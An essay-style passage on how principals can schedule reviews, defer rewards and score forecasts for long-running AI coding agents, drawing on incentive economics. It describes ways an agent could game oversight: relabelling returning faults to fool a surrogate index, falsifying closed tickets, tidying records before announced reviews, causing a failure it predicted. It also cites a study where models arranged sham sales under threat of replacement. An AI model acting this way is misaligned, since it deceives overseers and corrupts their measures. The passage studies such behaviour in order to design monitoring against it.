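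Automatic rules also miss errors of judgement. In *Cadence*, a monitor with fixed rules never intervened in 35 of the 152 software problems that the agent failed to solve. In those cases the agent had changed the wrong code, changed the right code wrongly or fixed only part of the fault. *Cadence* instead uses a language model as the inspector. Each inspection that finds nothing serious lengthens the wait until the next one, and a serious mistake resets it to the minimum. With this schedule, one coding agent solved 76 more of 300 problems than it did alone.

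That benefit has been tested, but the test measured whether the agent fixed the fault, not how the code held up afterwards. The inspector also treats a persistent lack of progress as a serious problem, so it might interrupt a 12-week rebuild that was going well unless its instructions explained what progress on a rebuild looks like.

Review helps more in some cases than in others. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied certain types of action. Each time an agent proposed one, they chose at random whether a reviewer would check it first. In a simulated shop, review made success more likely for several kinds of order handling. In another set of tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved. A principal with limited reviewing time could use such a trial to find out which actions to check.

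### Longer scoring windows

In the software case, a one-year scoring window is long enough for a rebuild that starts in January. But a rebuild takes 22 weeks to pay for itself, so one started in week 32 or later would still look like a loss at the end of the year. An agent that cares about its score would probably not start any rebuilds from that week until the year ends.

A principal can reduce this problem by putting a value on what the agent leaves behind. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler, for example, the final score deducts future orders lost through incomplete deliveries and writes off stock that is unlikely to sell before it spoils.

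The equivalent in software is technical debt, the extra future work created by changes that meet an immediate need. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures it by comparing what later agents can achieve with and without an earlier agent's change. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) has agents redo a project's past changes, then compares how fast indicators of debt grow from release to release when agents make the changes and when people do. The first method seems better for a final score, since it directly measures how difficult later work becomes.

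There is some evidence of this difficulty. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that building on agent-written code often added maintenance work, even when the agent had made only one earlier change. The study did not follow longer chains of changes, so it doesn't show how much technical debt would build up over a year.

A long review window also makes it harder to train a model, because the developer has to wait for the result and then work out which of thousands of actions caused it. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a household task. One common training method gave every action in a run the same credit, −2.50, so it penalised useful steps as much as mistakes. Another method gave its highest credit, 8.10, to a detour.

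Luck makes it harder to judge one week's decision from an annual total. If each week adds an independent random amount with the same variance, the annual total has 52 times the variance of a single week's result. The developer would then need 52 times as many runs to detect the decision's effect from annual totals as from that week's result alone. Rewarding intermediate progress can help, if the designer makes the agent lose the reward when it loses the progress.

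### Deferred reward and clawback

A principal can also hold back part of the reward until later results arrive. Under a clawback, the principal pays earlier but can demand the money back. Britain, for example, requires banks to defer bonuses by three to seven years for staff who take major risks, and to keep those bonuses open to clawback for seven to ten years.

Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, propose holding a chief executive's future pay in an account of cash and company shares. The executive can withdraw only part of it each year, and some stays locked after retirement. This removes the gain from raising the share price just before leaving. Edmans and colleagues prefer gradual release to clawback because it prevents early payment, whereas clawback needs a board willing to reclaim money.

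The account also has to preserve the executive's incentive after bad luck. Suppose extra effort would raise the company's value by 10 percent but feels to the executive like losing 6 percent of pay. The account must then be 60 percent shares. If it holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash and the share price halves, the company has to convert $1.2 million of the cash into shares to get back to 60 percent. A deferred reward for the software agent would need a similar adjustment, because a reward that depends on a cost target the agent can no longer meet has no further effect.

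How long should the principal wait? In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, waiting brings better information about what the agent did, but an impatient agent values late pay less. One of their examples fits the software case well. An agent who chooses the short-term action succeeds half the time in every period. An agent who chooses the long-term action succeeds in period *t* with probability

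1 − ρ^*t*,

where ρ is between 0.5 and 1. With ρ at 0.8 and monthly periods, the long-term action succeeds 20 percent of the time in the first month, 59 percent in the fourth and 83 percent in the eighth. In each of the first three months, a success is therefore evidence that the agent chose the short-term action.

In the simplest version of the model, the principal pays only for the record that most strongly suggests the long-term action. Here, that means three failures followed by nothing but successes. If this record is *L* times as likely under the long-term action as under the short-term one, the expected cost of motivating the agent is

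exp(*dt*) / (1 − 1/*L*)

times the extra effort that the long-term action takes, where *d* is the gap between the agent's discount rate and the principal's. With *d* at 5 percent a month, the costs are as follows.

| Month of payment | *L* | Cost as a multiple of the extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 1.62 |
| 12 | 136 | 1.84 |

Month 8 is the cheapest. After that, the record is already so informative that further waiting mostly annoys the agent.

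When a regulator sets the wait before bonuses are paid, it can be too long for other reasons. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose shareholders want managers to take too little care over risk because they expect a government bailout. Shareholders still design the pay, so a rule that delays bonuses also makes careful management more expensive for them. In the model, moderate deferral reliably increases care only if managers have good offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always reduces it. A clawback on bonuses adds little, because shareholders can move pay into the fixed salary.

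Even a well-designed contract leaves some short-termism. In *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, the best contract defers pay, but managers still manipulate results more in their final years. This evidence is theoretical and concerns people.

With AI agents, the idea is easiest to apply to the company that supplies them. A customer could withhold 30 percent of the fee until six months after the work ends, which would give the supplier a reason to build agents that repair designs. A supplier short of cash might charge more or refuse, as an impatient manager would.

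The meaning of deferral is less obvious for the model. A developer could delay the training update until the late result is known. The nearest thing to a clawback would be to undo an update that later turned out to have rewarded bad work, but restoring the old weights would also discard everything the model had learned since. Delaying the update seems better, for much the same reason that Edmans and colleagues prefer gradual release. Both uses are proposals.

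### Early measures that predict late results

If waiting for the late result is impractical, the principal can try to predict it from early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction. It uses older data to estimate how the early measures relate to the late result, then applies that relationship to a new experiment that has only the early measures.

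The calculation is short if the relationship is linear. Suppose that, in records of other products, each 10-point fall in the share of faults that return is associated with $12,000 less in costs the following year, and each hour saved on a standard change with $1,500 less. If a rebuild lowers the share of returning faults by 25 points and saves four hours on a standard change, the predicted saving is $30,000 + $6,000 = $36,000.

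The prediction is sound under three conditions. First, the comparison between treatments must be fair, as it is when the researcher assigns them at random. Second, once we know the early measures, also knowing the treatment must not improve our prediction of the late result. Third, the early measures must predict the late result in the new setting as they did in the old one.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, which urged people to take any job they could get, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later results and predicted them with data from three other places.

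| Data used | Estimated effect on employment over nine years |
|---|---|
| All nine years in Riverside | 6.4 points |
| Riverside's average effect over the first six quarters | 11.7 points |
| Surrogate index from the first quarter | 1.1 points |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | 6.1 points |

The programme's effect faded, so the early results taken at face value would have made it look nearly twice as good as it was. The index built from six quarters of results corrected for this well. A direct test showed that an index built from three quarters or fewer left out part of the programme's effect. That test needs the late results, so a principal who wants to use an index has to wait for them at least once.

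An AI agent can break the second condition on purpose or by accident. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advertisement may predict sales when advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without selling anything. The software agent could likewise record returning faults as new ones, and the index would then predict $30,000 from a change in labels. Athey and colleagues suggest using several measures, which makes this harder, but training against the index gives the agent many chances to find a way round all of them. It is therefore safer to use an index to compare review schedules than to use it as a reward in training.

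The third condition is also doubtful in software. The records may come from products that people maintained, and the same test coverage could mean something different when an agent wrote the tests.

### Forecasts scored later

The agent often knows things about a slow project that the principal doesn't. At each review, the principal could ask it for a forecast, such as the probability that the billing module will produce fewer than three tickets a week six months after the job ends. The principal would score the forecast when that date arrives.

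The scoring rule should be proper, which means that the agent does best on average by stating what it believes. The most familiar example, the Brier score, charges a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the agent believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected penalty is

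*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The agent can change only the second term, which is zero when the forecast is honest. When *q* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for a forecast of certainty.

However, exaggerating a forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the agent's expected penalty by only 0.01. If the principal cancels any project with a forecast below 0.8, the agent has a strong incentive to say 0.8. The principal could raise the penalty or base the decision on a forecast from another model that has no stake in the project.

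Accuracy can also become a goal in itself. Patching is predictable, so an agent might be 95 percent sure of its results and expect a penalty of about 0.05, against 0.21 for a rebuild. If accuracy counts heavily, the scoring rule favours patching. The principal can remove the part of the penalty due to unavoidable uncertainty by subtracting the penalty of another forecaster who predicts the same plan, but the agent may then prefer plans that the other forecaster misjudges. An agent could even predict failure and then cause it, so forecasts should carry much less weight than results.

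An accurate forecast also does not ensure that the agent will act on it, as the buyers in the simulated wholesaler showed. Scoring the forecasts of agents on long jobs is still a proposal, and it would probably do more to inform the principal than to change what the agent does.

### What is different about AI agents

A developer can test two review schedules on copies of the same model from the same starting point, which a manager can't do with an employee. Researchers can also restart a recorded run partway through, as they did with the simulated wholesaler. This helps them work out which actions led to the result of a long task. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so researchers may learn little about the next model from 100 runs of this one.

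The sensible review schedule also depends on how often new models arrive. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, note that evaluators have less and less time to study each system before another appears. By the time the software agent's six-month result is in, its developer may have retired the agent. In that case, the result can still affect the supplier's payment, the training of later models and the choice of review schedule, but not the agent that did the work.

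Simulation can shorten the wait for long-term results, as it did when customers rated chatbots after a simulated purchase. It suits software better than most work. For example, a principal could have another agent carry out a year of recorded change requests on the rebuilt module in a few days. But the requests come from users of the old product, so they won't show how people respond to the new one.

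An agent may also respond to reviews that it only reads about. In Sugiura and colleagues' simulated coffee market, a few sentences about a revenue target and being replaced led some models to arrange sham sales. A maintenance agent could find a similar warning in an old ticket or a shared calendar and assume it applies. It seems sensible for the agent's instructions to state which reviews count and which don't, though nobody has shown that models will believe them.

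Letting an agent set its own schedule is risky. In *ReLiveGym*, which replays weeks of real events, agents that could choose how long to sleep between checks usually chose an interval at the start and kept it. The typical interval changed by less than an hour from week to week.

### A schedule for the software agent

The following schedule is a proposal that combines these tools.

| When | What the principal checks | What the result may affect |
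|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Spending, outages, security alerts and lost data | Whether to pause the agent or reverse a change |
| On random dates, about once a month | A sample of closed tickets, and any changes to the tests | Corrections, or dismissal for false records, but never for slow progress |
| At milestones, such as an approved design or a working new module | Whether the work meets criteria agreed in advance, and the agent's latest forecast | Whether to continue, and the budget for the next stage |
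| Six months after the end | Cost of tickets over all 18 months, the difficulty of standard changes and the accuracy of the forecasts | The supplier's held-back fee, training updates and the choice of agent for later jobs |

Closed tickets are best checked on random dates, because an agent could tidy its records before a review it knew about. If 10 percent of closed tickets were false, a random sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. The rebuild is better reviewed at milestones, when there is something to judge.

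The six-month check addresses neglect in the last weeks of the job. If the module keeps generating tickets at the same rate and someone closes them promptly, those six months cost another $52,000 after patching and $10,400 after rebuilding.

The milestone review is the weakest part of this schedule, because a reviewer may be unable to tell a sound unfinished design from a bad one. Reviewers also can't practically read everything the agent did. One research task that Pilditch and colleagues examined generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them from helper agents. Their software uses language models to label each stage of the work and links every label to the original record. It showed that the agent had spent its effort on operations and on writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained search for hypotheses. The same approach could show whether a maintenance agent was working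 on the design or only patching, though a label can be wrong even when several models assign the same one.

### An experiment on the review interval

Researchers could also use the software case to run the missing experiment on how often an agent expects a review. They would start copies of one model with the same code, year of recorded requests, tools and computing budget. Every copy would see the same weekly figures. The researchers would randomly assign each copy to be told that it will be judged every week, every month or every quarter, and replaced if its results are poor.

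The review interval has to vary without changing the total risk of replacement over a given period. If an agent with a large backlog has a 12 percent risk of replacement at each quarterly review, the risk has to be about 4 percent at each monthly review and about 1 percent at each weekly one. The instructions should state these risks, because agents can respond only to the risks they expect.

Replacing agents would also make the results harder to interpret, since a poor outcome could come from the agent's choices or from losing the agent halfway through a rebuild. The researchers can again use copies to separate the two. Whenever an agent is due for dismissal under the rule, they can split the run, keeping the agent in one branch and replacing it in the other. The branches that keep the original agent would show the effect of its choices, and comparing them with the successors' branches would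 show how much the dismissals helped or hurt.

The main measures would be the cost of handling tickets over the year and the following six months, and how much difficulty a different model has making standard changes to the final code. The test should include some modules that are worth rebuilding and some that are not, because otherwise an agent that rebuilt everything would look far-sighted.

If costs vary between runs with a standard deviation of $25,000, the researchers would need about 100 runs per schedule for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $10,000 difference. That is a lot for a long task, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that evaluators can usually run only a few repetitions. But Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs of 90 simulated days, so 300 runs of a simplified year should be possible.

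The results also show why the comparison groups matter. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection of customers by 13 percentage points in runs where poor service drove customers away, and by 26 points in runs where customers did not react. The 13-point increase is therefore not by itself evidence that the agent learned from losing customers.

Sawarni and colleagues' coin tosses give an agent the same odds of review at every step, so by themselves they show only what a review does when it happens. To learn how expecting a review changes an agent's behaviour, researchers have to give different runs different expectations from the start. They could also add runs with the same reviews but no risk of replacement.
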